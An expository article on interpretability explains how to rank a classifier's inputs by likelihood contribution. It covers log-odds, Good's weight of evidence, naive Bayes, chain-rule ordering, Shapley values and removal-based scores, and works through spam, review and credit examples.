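# Explaining a classifier's prediction by ranking its inputs by likelihood contribution

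## Classifiers, probabilities and the argument for ranking inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter labels an email as spam or not spam, and a diagnostic system labels a scan as healthy or diseased. People who depend on a classifier often want to know why it put a particular input in a particular class. One common answer is a list of the few parts of the input that most raised the probability of that class, such as some words of the email or a patch of the scan. Making the list takes little more than arithmetic, but interpreting it is harder, because treating the highest-scoring items as the reason for the classification relies on several assumptions, each of which can be false.

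### Probabilities, odds and logits

The input items that receive scores are also called features. Many classifiers return a probability for every class as well as the name of a class. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call these "probabilistic classifiers" in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The class probability, p(y|x), is the probability that the classifier gives to class y for input x. It describes only the classifier's output, and a badly trained classifier can give 0.99 to the wrong class.

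A probability p is also commonly expressed as odds, p/(1−p), or as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds. Textbooks mostly use natural logarithms, whose unit equals about 1.44 bits.

Jurafsky and Martin classify a film review as positive or negative with logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. For this review the sum, called the logit (z), is 0.833. In a two-class problem, the logit is the log-odds in natural units. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts it into a probability of 0.70 for "positive", leaving 0.30 for "negative". The odds of "positive" are therefore about 2.3 to 1, and the log-odds are 1.20 bits.

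Log-odds suit explanations better than raw probabilities because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. One more bit of evidence moves p from 0.50 to 0.67, but only from 0.99 to 0.995. The same evidence can therefore look large or negligible on the probability scale, depending on how close the rest of the input has already brought p to 0 or 1.

With more than two classes, the classifier computes one logit per class and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. A single logit is then no longer the log-odds of its class. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) states for language models, so only the differences between logits determine the probabilities.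 If two classes have logits of 3.2 and 1.2, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the second, whatever the remaining classes are.

A language model is a classifier of this kind with very many classes. Given any text, it assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, show a model that, given "So long and thanks for", assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The log-odds of "all" are −0.35 bits, so even the most probable class can have negative log-odds. A language model can also do ordinary classification. For example, the user can ask for the sentiment of a sentence and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The input items are then the words of the prompt.

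### Two meanings of "likelihood"

A likelihood is based on the probability of the data under a given hypothesis. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, defined the likelihood of a parameter value as proportional to the probability of the observed data if the parameter had that value. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, recounts that Fisher's undergraduate paper of 1912 had referred to the "most probable set of values" for the parameters, but that by 1922 he insisted likelihood was not a loose synonym for probability.

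In classification, the hypothesis is a class y and the data is an input x, so the likelihood is p(x|y), the probability of the input given the class. Naive Bayes, an older kind of text classifier, computes this probability for a document under each class and multiplies it by the prior, the probability of the class before anyone has looked at the document. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* labels the first factor "likelihood".

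Logistic regression computes p(y|x) directly, without computing how probable the review is. Jurafsky and Martin still call the logarithm of p(y|x) a log likelihood. This is correct in Fisher's sense during training, when the hypothesis is a set of weights and the data are the correct labels. Once the weights are fixed after training, "the likelihood of the class" just means the class probability. For the film review, the logarithm of this probability is about −0.5 bits, while the log-odds are 1.20 bits, so it is worth checking which of the two a given method reports.

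A likelihood contribution is the change in the log-probability or log-odds of a class that a method attributes to one input. Bayes' theorem connects this to the older sense of likelihood, the probability of the input given the class. In an example from *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a cough doubles the odds of flu, which means that a cough is twice as probable in people with flu as in people without it. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio, one bit, is the weight of evidence. This equivalence holds only within a single set of probabilities. If coughs are twice as common among real flu patients but a classifier ignores them, a ratio computed from patient records doesn't show how coughs affect the classifier's prediction.

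### Attribution, selection and the top k

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) separates local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The film-review classifier's weight on negative words is −5.0 for every review, but their contribution depends on how many a review contains. This review contains two, which together lower its log-odds by 10 natural units. Exclamation marks have a weight of 2.0 but contribute nothing to this prediction because the review has none. Ranking by likelihood contribution is a local method, unlike classical feature selection, which chooses the inputs that a model will use for every case.

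Explanations also differ in form. An attribution gives every input item a number, while a selection only names a subset of the items. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), by the same three researchers, catalogues methods that make the classifier predict without some of the items. Counting variants separately, 21 of its 29 entries are attributions and eight are selections. A top-k list starts as an attribution and becomes a selection when only the top k items are kept, so *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) counts a ranking with a cut-off as a selection.

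The method has three steps:

1. Score each input item by its likelihood contribution.
2. Sort the items by score.
3. Report the k highest-ranked items as the explanation.

For the scores, a common recipe is to delete one item, run the model again and record the change; *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) still defines its target that way. Logistic regression needs no deletions, since its log-odds are already a sum with one term per item. The constant adds 0.1 bits, and the items of the film review supply the rest:

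| Input item | Value | Weight | Contribution to "positive" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 3 | 2.5 | +10.8 |
| Length (natural log of 66) | 4.19 | 0.7 | +4.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | +2.2 |
| Exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| The word "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −14.4 |

With k = 2, the explanation is "positive words and length". Length looks out of place. It contributes 4.2 bits because the sum implicitly compares this review with a one-word text, whose log length is zero. Compared with another review of the same length, it would contribute nothing.

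The ranking also depends on how the signs of the scores are treated. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) defines top-k selection on non-negative scores, which one can get by dropping the signs. The negative words, which are the strongest evidence against the class that the classifier chose, then come first in the list. The paper also describes an alternative to a fixed k, which keeps the fewest items whose scores add up to a set share of the total.

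The reason for shortening the list of inputs is psychological. Conti and colleagues cite research in the cognitive and social sciences in which people explain an event by a few salient factors and relative to some alternative. A reader given the full list will pick out a few inputs anyway, whether it has six numbers or six thousand.

### The five premises

Someone who offers a top-k list as the reason for a prediction relies on an argument, even if they don't state it. The argument has five premises, and each can fail in a different way.

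1. *A number can express an item's contribution to the prediction.* This fails if the item's effect depends on which other items are present.
2. *The numbers are comparable, so they order the items.* This fails if the scores refer to different outputs or different points of comparison.
3. *The first k items together account for the prediction.* This fails if those items alone do not reproduce it, or if the other items would have produced it without them.
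4. *The order reports what the model relies on.* This fails if the scores track something else, such as an item's association with the label in the data.
5. *A reader learns from the values of the items shown why the classifier made the prediction.* This fails if the choice of items carries information that their values lack.

Logistic regression meets premise 1 almost perfectly, since each term of the sum stays the same regardless of the others. In language, a word's contribution usually depends on the words around it. Jurafsky and Martin mention a handwritten rule that calls a text positive if it contains "love" with no "don't" before it. Under that rule, deleting "love" from "I love it" removes the only reason to call the text positive, but deleting it from "I don't love it" changes nothing. The word therefore has no single contribution until someone chooses how to average over its contexts,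 and the result depends on that choice.

Contributions may not be comparable even when every number is exact. In a three-class version of the review classifier, with a neutral class added, an exclamation mark adds 3.5 to the logit for positive and 3.1 to the logit for negative, and subtracts 5.3 from the logit for neutral. It therefore contributes 12.7 bits for positive over neutral but 0.6 bits for positive over negative. Whether it belongs near the top of the list depends on which classes the reader is comparing, and a list that mixed the two comparisons would have no meaningful order.

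The analyst has even more to choose when explaining a text generator. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies, among other things, which output to explain and which items can receive credit. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words it has already generated are the best predictors of "noir". If only the words of the prompt can receive credit, it goes to "black". Both rankings can be correct because they cover different sets of words.

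The film review also raises a problem for premise 3. If we keep only the top two items, the positive words and the length, and set everything else to zero, the classifier still predicts "positive". But the probability rises from 0.70 to above 0.9999, because this removes the negative words and the "no", which together subtracted about 16 bits. The pronouns are not on the list, yet setting them alone to zero flips the prediction to negative, with probability 0.66. "Account for" therefore needs an exact definition before anyone can say whether a list accounts for a prediction.

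Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured a different mismatch in language models that answer questions from supplied passages. They compared accuracy with no passages, with all passages, with only the top-ranked ones and with all except the top-ranked ones. For Llama 3 8B and a scoring method named TokenShapley, the top-ranked passage alone recovered 46% of the accuracy gain from the full set, but removing it lost only 6% of that gain. Most likely, other passages held the same information. Such a ranking may help a reader who wants supporting evidence, but it does not identify what the answer depended on.

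Premise 4 has a related problem, which Trinh and colleagues illustrate with a passage of software documentation. The passage correctly states that a certain command works in one version of the programming library pandas. If the model has already learned that fact in training, deleting the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage scores close to an irrelevant one. The score correctly measures the effect of the deletion, but it doesn't distinguish redundant passages from irrelevant ones. A system that discards low-scoring passages would therefore throw away the text someone needs to check the answer.

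The fifth premise concerns the reader. Puli and colleagues imagine a method for explaining diagnoses that distinguish bacterial pneumonia from the common cold. It shows the patient's height when pneumonia is the probable diagnosis and the patient's hair colour otherwise. A reader who works out the pattern can recover the diagnosis from which item appears, so the explanation predicts the label very well, but the reader learns nothing about the patient's lungs from the height itself. Sorting by sensible contribution scores would be unlikely to put height first. But a ranking can still depend on inputs it doesn't display, and a test that only checks how well a selection predicts the label can give this one a perfect score.

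## Likelihood ratios as scores for individual inputs

Naive Bayes, like logistic regression, produces a sum with one term per input. Each term compares how often an item occurs in one class with how often it occurs in the other, so anyone with labelled data can check it. Premise 1, that a number can express an item's contribution to the prediction, holds exactly for naive Bayes. Bayes' theorem explains why, and also why problems arise when the items depend on one another.

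### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), defined the weight of evidence, which was one bit for the cough in the flu example, for any evidence e and hypothesis h:

woe(h : e) = log [ p(e | h) / p(e | not h) ]

Let h be "this email is spam" and e the word "free". If "free" occurs in 40% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the weight of evidence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A word equally common in both classes has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero, and a word more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight.

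Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each class after the word has appeared:

p(spam | e) = p(e | spam) × p(spam) / p(e)

p(not spam | e) = p(e | not spam) × p(not spam) / p(e)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels p(e). What remains is the odds of spam after seeing the word, which equal the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

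posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

Good gave an argument for choosing this measure of support over others. Suppose the weight depends only on p(e|h) and p(e|not h), and the final probability depends only on the weight and the initial probability. Then the weight must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. If the weights of separate pieces of evidence must also add up, the logarithm is the natural choice, leaving only the unit to choose.

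Alan Turing used the same quantity in the Second World War to break the German naval Enigma cipher. He took logarithms to base 10 and named the unit a ban. According to Good, a tenth of a ban, or deciban, is about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. This is about a third of a bit. If Good is right, a ranking based on smaller differences means little to a reader.

### The sum in naive Bayes

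Naive Bayes assumes that the items occur independently of one another within each class. The probability of a whole email given "spam" is then the product of the probabilities of its words given "spam", and the same holds for legitimate mail. The logarithm of the ratio of these two products is a sum with one weight of evidence per word:

log-odds(spam | x) = log-odds(spam) + woe(spam : x₁) + … + woe(spam : xₙ)

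Suppose that 40% of all mail is spam and that an email contains three informative words, "free", "prize" and "meeting". Starting from the prior and adding one word at a time gives:

| Term | Odds or likelihood ratio | Bits | Probability of spam so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2/3 | −0.58 | 0.40 |
| "free" | 8 | +3 | 0.84 |
| "prize" | 4 | +2 | 0.96 |
| "meeting" | 1/5 | −2.32 | 0.81 |

The total is about 2.1 bits, or odds of 4.3 to 1. With k = 2, the explanation is "free" and "prize".

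Each word contributes the same number of bits (third column) in any order, but how much it changes the probability depends on which words came before it. For this reason, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) explained the log-odds instead of the probability in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*. They treated the terms of naive Bayes and logistic regression as the true importance scores and tested two popular attribution tools against them on 20 datasets: LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. In some cases the tools' rankings correlated only weakly, or negatively, with the true scores.

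Such disagreement doesn't always mean that a tool has made an error. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, use an analytical Shapley value for naive Bayes, which is the item's log-likelihood ratio minus the average of that ratio over a reference population. This average differs between inputs, so subtracting it can change their order. Suppose 96% of spam and 30% of legitimate emails contain a link. A link then scores 1.7 bits and ranks below "prize", which scores about 2 bits. But a missing link scores −4.1 bits and the average over all mail is −0.9 bits, so the Shapley value of a link that is present is 2.5 bits. For a rare word such as "prize", the average is close to zero, so its value stays at about 2 bits and it now ranks below the link. Both rankings are exact, but the log-likelihood ratio is measured from a ratio of 1 and the Shapley value from the average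 over all mail.

The prior is separate from the word scores. If only 10% of mail were spam, "free", "prize" and "meeting" would keep their scores, but the probability of spam would fall to 0.42 and the filter would let the email through. Someone who saw only the word scores could not tell the two situations apart. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) therefore require an explanation to show the base rate separately from the evidence. They cite research on the base-rate fallacy, including a study in which most doctors overestimated the probability of breast cancer roughly tenfold. Separating them may not be enough, though, since most practitioners in their later user study still struggled with prior probabilities.

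### Items that repeat each other

The independence assumption is almost always false for real inputs. For example, if "Las" and "Vegas" always occur together and each is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, naive Bayes adds 2 bits for each word. But the pair is also only four times as common in spam, so the two words together are worth 2 bits. With a prior spam probability of 0.4, the classifier reports 0.91 when the correct probability is 0.73.

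*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates the mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. Two different newspapers that rely on the same wire report would give him better evidence, but not as much as two independent reports.

Most dependence in real data is partial, and it often comes from a shared cause. Suppose 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate emails are advertisements, and that "discount" and "offer" each appear in 90% of advertisements and 10% of other emails, independently within each group. Each word alone contributes 1.5 bits, so naive Bayes gives the pair 3.0 bits, but the correct figure is 1.9. Further words of the same sort add almost nothing, because they can only confirm that the email is an advertisement, and knowing that for certain contributes 2 bits. Naive Bayes still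 adds 1.5 bits for each. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a method for estimating probabilities with language models, derives the correlation that a hidden common cause produces and warns that ignoring it can make predictions systematically overconfident.

*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) found the same effect in a knowledge base for diagnosing lymph-node diseases. The knowledge base already clustered features with obvious dependencies, but naive Bayes overcounted the support from features with subtler ones and produced probability distributions that were too sharply peaked.

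One remedy is to drop repeated features before training. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) starts from a classifier with three features and adds a fourth that duplicates the first, which gives the first twice as much influence as either of the others. The paper's algorithm selects a subset of the features to avoid including highly correlated ones. The paper also notes that naive Bayes predicts well in many domains that seem to contain strong dependencies. This is probably partly because choosing the right class only requires the log-odds to have the right sign, and double counting often exaggerates a total whose sign was already right.

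The doubled score correctly explains why this classifier reported 0.91, because the classifier did add +2 for "Las" and +2 for "Vegas". It is an error only if the reader takes it as a measure of how strongly these words indicate spam, in which case it overstates the evidence by a factor of four in the odds.

A model's log-likelihood ratio can be read as a weight of evidence only if it is calibrated (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025, *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*). For example, inputs with a total score of 4 bits must be 16 times as common in one class as in the other. A 4-bit score is too high for emails whose only informative words are "Las" and "Vegas", because these emails are only four times as common in spam.

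Even calibrated scores can favour the wrong class. In an example from Good, the evidence supports the true hypothesis by an average of 16 decibans (a factor of 40), and the number of decibans is normally distributed across cases. In about one case in 740, the evidence favours the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100, so a list of correct scores would look like very persuasive support for the wrong class.

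### The chain rule and the order of the items

Weights of evidence also add up without independence, provided each new item is weighed in the light of the earlier ones. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, writes the rule for two pieces of evidence as follows:

woe(h : e₁ and e₂) = woe(h : e₁) + woe(h : e₂ | e₁)

The last term is the logarithm of p(e₂ | e₁, h) / p(e₂ | e₁, not h). If e₁ and e₂ are independent within each class, knowing e₁ doesn't change these probabilities, and the rule reduces to the naive Bayes sum. In the "Las Vegas" case, "Vegas" is certain in both classes once "Las" has appeared, so the ratio is 1, "Vegas" adds zero bits, and the total is the correct 2 bits. Good points out that conditioning on everything already used prevents double counting, because using the same evidence again adds zero weight.

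The drawback is that an item's score now depends on the order in which the items are scored. Starting with "Las" gives it 2 bits and "Vegas" 0, while starting with "Vegas" does the reverse. Nothing in the email or the probabilities justifies choosing one order over the other, yet with k = 1 the order determines which word the reader sees. For "discount" and "offer" the split is less extreme, at 1.5 bits for the first word scored and 0.4 for the second.

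*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) also describes the opposite case. Suppose two characteristics of a loan applicant behave like independent coin flips, and the risk of default depends only on whether they differ. Neither is informative by itself, so the chain rule gives zero to the first and all the evidence to the second. Coming last therefore raises the score of an input that matters only in combination with another, but lowers the score of one that repeats another.

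Scoring every item as if it came last would treat them all alike, but Sudjianto and Burakov prove that the scores can then add up to less or more than the total. Two duplicate indicators of a missed payment both score zero, although the missed payment is informative. The two coin flips each score the full amount, so their sum is twice the evidence. Averaging each item's score over all orders restores the total and splits the credit equally in both examples. This average is the Shapley value.

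Another option is to group related items and score them as one. "Las Vegas" becomes a single item worth 2 bits, so the order in which the two words are scored no longer matters. Sudjianto and Burakov do this with the limit, balance and utilisation of a credit line. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so it adds no evidence once the other two are known. Grouping works best when someone knows in advance which items overlap. The lymph-node system shows how easy it is to miss less obvious overlaps.

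Grouping also doesn't help when the effect of one group depends on another. Conventional credit scorecards give each category of a characteristic a fixed weight of evidence, computed over the whole population, and multiply it by a regression coefficient. A utilisation of 85% therefore gets the same weight for a customer with fifteen years of clean credit history as for one with two years and recent missed payments. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated data in which a short credit history raised the risk of default when utilisation was low and lowered it when utilisation was above about 18%. A fixed score for a short history would have the wrong sign for some of these applicants.

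### Weights of evidence for other classifiers

Most classifiers of practical interest have many classes and thousands of inputs and don't compute likelihood ratios. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues built a general explanation method on the chain rule, and *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* developed it further.

The method handles many classes by ruling them out in stages, each with its own ranking of the inputs. For a patient whom the classifier diagnoses with flu, the first stage might present the evidence for viral diseases against bacterial ones, and the second the evidence for flu against other viral diseases. If the classes have no natural hierarchy, the algorithm looks for the split with the largest weight of evidence, minus a penalty for uneven splits. Each stage then removes about half of the remaining classes, so a thousand diseases take around ten stages.

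Because there are many inputs, the method divides them into groups, such as patches of an image or related symptoms, and applies the chain rule to the groups. The order of the groups still affects their scores. The 2019 algorithm repeatedly picks the remaining group with the largest weight, while the 2021 version also allows a random order. The user sees the prior log-odds and the groups with the largest weights. The researchers suggest a cut-off of 2 for the absolute weight, a rule of thumb from Good. Their tutorial uses natural units, in which 2 equals 2.9 bits. With this cut-off, the explanation of the spam email would shrink to only the word "free".

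In the first of two demonstrations, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, which describe cell samples by 30 measurements. They combined these into 10 groups by type, with one group containing the mean, standard error and worst value of the area, for example. In the case they show, the classifier predicts a malignant tumour because the concavity and compactness of the cells weigh very strongly in favour, while the prior, the radius and the area all weigh slightly against. The scores describe the classifier exactly, since it computes the likelihoods itself. They may not measure the real evidence as accurately, because naive Bayes adds up radius and area as if they were independent, although the two must be closely related.

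The second demonstration explained a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The groups were blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and one stage compared the digits 4 and 9 with 3 and 7. The blocks with strong evidence for 4 and 9 covered parts of the image that would look out of place in a 3 or a 7. This result is plausible, but it comes from a single image judged by eye.

The neural network computes p(class | image) but not p(block | class), so the researchers trained a second model to estimate p(block | class). They used a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that learns the probability of an image piece by piece, and shuffled the blocks during training so that their order would affect the scores less. For black-box classifiers in general, they fit the second model to the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels, so the scores describe how inputs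 are associated with those predictions, including the wrong ones.

This estimation step is the method's main weakness. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* tested it on a naive Bayes classifier whose true weights the researchers knew but hid from the method. The estimates improved with more samples and got worse with more inputs. But the second model assumed independence, like the classifier, so the test could not show what happens when the second model has the wrong form. The paper acknowledges that estimating such probabilities for complex data such as images remains difficult.

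Even logistic regression, which computes only p(y|x), doesn't determine these likelihoods. The 2021 paper shows that the product of an input and its weight equals a weight of evidence if the inputs are independent within each class and the constant equals the prior log-odds. The 10.8 bits for positive words in the film review are an exact part of the classifier's sum, but they don't by themselves imply that three positive words are about 1,800 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

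An input can have a correctly estimated weight even though it should not count. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) gives the example of dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion. The hair can have a high weight of evidence, but a clinician should ignore it. The paper suggests multiplying each weight by an importance factor set by an expert. That may improve decisions, but the adjusted terms no longer add up to the log-odds in Bayes' rule, so they don't explain the original prediction.

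Sudjianto and Burakov avoid estimating p(input | class). By Bayes' theorem, the weight of an item given all the others equals the log-odds with the item minus the log-odds without it, so the method needs only a second prediction that leaves the item out. Suppose applicants who share all of someone's other characteristics default 10% of the time, and adding that person's use of credit raises the figure to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the use of credit has a weight of 1.2 bits.

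The researchers compared two of the several ways to obtain that prediction, using a simulation where they could compute the true weights. One was to train a separate model on the outcomes without the item. The other was to use regression to average the full model's predictions over applicants who share the remaining characteristics. Averaging came closer to the true weights as long as the full model was accurate.

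## Scores from removing one input at a time

A neural network returns p(y|x) without the separate terms that naive Bayes and logistic regression add up. Premise 1, that a number can express an item's contribution to the prediction, therefore needs another basis. The usual method is to remove the item, run the classifier again and record the change. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed this in 2008 to explain single predictions, and researchers now apply the same idea to language models. The method always produces a number, but that number depends heavily on how the item is removed.

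### The score and its cost

Let x₋ᵢ stand for the input without item i. The removal score of the item is the drop in log-probability:

score(i) = log p(y|x) − log p(y|x₋ᵢ)

Many methods use log-odds instead, which changes the numbers but not the order of the items within one prediction. A positive score means the class becomes less probable without the item, and a negative score means the item was evidence against the class.

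The algorithm runs the classifier once on the full input and once more for each item, so an input with n items requires n + 1 runs. This takes much less computation than methods that examine every combination of items. Covert and colleagues put the number of combinations at 2ⁿ, which is over a million for 20 items.

For a language model, the "class" can be a whole response. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the score to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It removes one component of the agent's record at a time and measures the average drop in log-probability per token of a later action. Without the averaging, long actions would tend to produce larger scores than short ones.

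Even n + 1 runs are too many when the items are the tokens of a long document. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* reduces the number by giving each token a removal value between 0 (kept) and 1 (removed). A single backward pass gives the exact slope of the output with respect to every removal value. The algorithm then estimates the curvature by changing random combinations of these values, and directly measures the few tokens for which the estimates are least reliable. The number of runs depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt, and the paper proves a matching lower bound. The guarantee requires a stability condition that limits how strongly the tokens can interact. Measurements on a small Llama model were consistent with this condition.

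According to the paper, there is also no agreed way to remove a token partially. Its method gradually removes the token from the network's attention mechanism, but other methods might not meet the stability condition.

### Four meanings of "removed"

Most classifiers need a value for every item, so "the input without item i" is not something they can process. As Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues recount in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko considered three solutions: mark the value as unknown, which few classifiers allow, retrain the classifier without the item, or average its predictions over the values that the item could have had. Later methods mostly choose among four procedures:

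- *Deletion* cuts a word out of the text and closes the gap.
- *A fixed stand-in* replaces the item with zero, a grey patch or a special token for unknown words.
- *Overall averaging* tries out values v of the item, weighted by how common they are in the data as a whole: Σ p(v) p(y | v, rest).
- *Conditional averaging* weights the same values by how probable they are given the other items: Σ p(v | rest) p(y | v, rest).

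If the items are independent of one another, the two averages are equal. If they are correlated, the procedures can disagree completely. Take a spam filter whose training data contain "Las" and "Vegas" together in 10% of emails and neither word in the rest. The filter gives a spam probability of 0.8 to emails with both words and 0.2 to emails with neither. No training email contains just one of the words, so the data do not determine what the filter does with such an email. Suppose it happens to return 0.2, and 0.5 when a blank marks the place of the missing word. Removing "Las" from an email with both words then gives:

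| Procedure | Input to the filter | Probability of spam | Score of "Las" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Vegas" | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| Fixed stand-in | blank, "Vegas" | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Overall averaging | "Las Vegas" (10%), "Vegas" (90%) | 0.26 | 3.5 |
| Conditional averaging | "Las Vegas" (100%) | 0.80 | 0 |

All the non-zero scores come from emails that nobody has ever sent. If training had left the filter with an output of 0.8 for either word alone, deletion would also give zero, even though the filter would treat every real email the same. The deletion score of 4 bits is still true of this filter, and it would matter to a spammer trying to get past it. Conditional averaging instead measures how much "Las" adds to the information in the rest of the email. This score need not be exactly zero. If "Las" came with "Vegas" in only 95% of cases, it would be 0.26 bits.

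Tables of personal data have the same problem. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) warns that shuffling one column can create retired children, or people who graduated from high school before they were born. Overall averaging makes the same kind of substitution for a single person. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes two correlated measurements whose real data lie along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points fill the whole square. Random forests and neural networks have to extrapolate to the corners that contain no real data, and in the paper's analysis this exaggerates the importance of correlated inputs.

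Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of inputs, only conditional averaging extends a classifier to incomplete inputs in a way that agrees with the rules of probability. This is a theoretical reason to prefer it. Overall averaging agrees with those rules only if the items are independent. Some common procedures do not remove the item. Blurring part of a photograph, for example, can leave a large object such as a mountain recognisable.

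The practical difficulty is estimating p(v | rest). One way to avoid this is to blank out random items during training, so that the classifier learns to treat a blank as "unknown". Covert and colleagues show that an optimally trained classifier of this kind outputs the conditional average directly, provided the blanks are chosen independently of the data. If blanks are introduced only after training, the classifier has not learned to treat them as "unknown".

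They also warn that conditional averaging can make an item look important although the classifier never uses it. This can happen only when several items are missing, because replacing a single item that the classifier ignores doesn't change its output. For example, if a filter reads only "Vegas" and both "Las" and "Vegas" are missing, restoring "Las" brings back the prediction, because "Las" implies "Vegas".

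### Removal scores as likelihood ratios

With conditional averaging, a removal score is also a likelihood ratio. Let r be the values of all items except xᵢ. Bayes' theorem, applied to inputs that share these values, gives:

p(y | xᵢ, r) = p(xᵢ | y, r) × p(y | r) / p(xᵢ | r)

Dividing both sides by p(y | r) gives the identity:

p(y | x) / p(y | r) = p(xᵢ | y, r) / p(xᵢ | r)

The logarithm of the left side is the removal score. The right side compares how probable the item is within class y with how probable it is overall, in both cases among inputs that agree on everything else. The same identity holds for "not y", and dividing one by the other turns the probabilities on the left into odds:

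odds(y | x) / odds(y | r) = p(xᵢ | y, r) / p(xᵢ | not y, r)

The logarithm of this ratio is the last term in Good's chain rule, so the log-odds version of the removal score is each item's weight of evidence, calculated as if that item came last.

In the spam email with "free", "prize" and "meeting", the odds of spam were 4.27 to 1. Without "free", they are 2/3 × 4 × 1/5, or 0.53 to 1. Removing "free" therefore divides the odds by 8, which gives a log-odds score of 3 bits, the same as the word's contribution to the naive Bayes sum. The log-probability score is 1.2 bits, because the probability of spam falls from 0.81 to 0.35. The right side of the first identity gives the same result. "Free" occurs in 40% of spam but in 17% of all emails that contain "prize" and "meeting", and 0.40/0.17 is about 2.3, or 1.2 bits.

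Other procedures can give scores other than 3 bits even in this simple model. Deletion gives 3 bits only if the filter ignores words that do not appear. If the filter treats absence as evidence, deleting "free" removes 3 bits of evidence for spam and adds 0.7 bits against it, for a score of 3.7, because the word is missing from 60% of spam and 95% of legitimate mail. Overall averaging gives 2.9 bits because it sets the chance that "free" appears to 19%, its frequency in all mail, instead of 17%.

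The identity requires all four probabilities to come from one joint distribution. For conditional averaging, this is the distribution that would result from drawing inputs from the data and labelling each one at random using the classifier's probabilities. The likelihoods therefore describe the classifier's labels, not the true ones.

The identity also implies an upper limit on the scores. Since p(xᵢ | y, r) cannot exceed 1, the drop in log-probability cannot exceed −log p(xᵢ | r). If the rest of the text makes a word 98% certain, that word can score at most 0.03 bits, whatever the classifier. The limit is looser for log-odds when the prediction is nearly certain, but with either measure, conditional removal gives low scores to inputs that the others make predictable.

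### Items that matter only together

Removal scores can mislead even when the inputs are independent. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's Boolean example has three binary inputs, A1, A2 and A3, and all eight combinations are equally common. The inputs are therefore independent, so overall and conditional averaging agree. The class C is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and otherwise 0. The classifier has learned this rule perfectly.

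Its probabilities are therefore 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds. To avoid this, the method replaces each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training cases and K the number of classes. With 16 cases and two classes, a probability of 1 becomes 17/18, or odds of 17 to 1, which is 4.09 bits. A probability of 0.5 stays at zero bits. An item therefore scores 4.09 bits for the predicted class if changing it would change the class, and zero if not:

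| A1, A2, A3 | Predicted class | Score of A1 | Score of A2 | Score of A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 1, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 0, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 or 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value 4.09 means little by itself, since it would be 9.97 with 1,000 training cases. The pattern of zeros is more informative. In the second row, only the mismatch between A2 and A3 prevents class 1, so only these two inputs have nonzero scores. In the third row, only A1 prevents class 1, so it has the only nonzero score.

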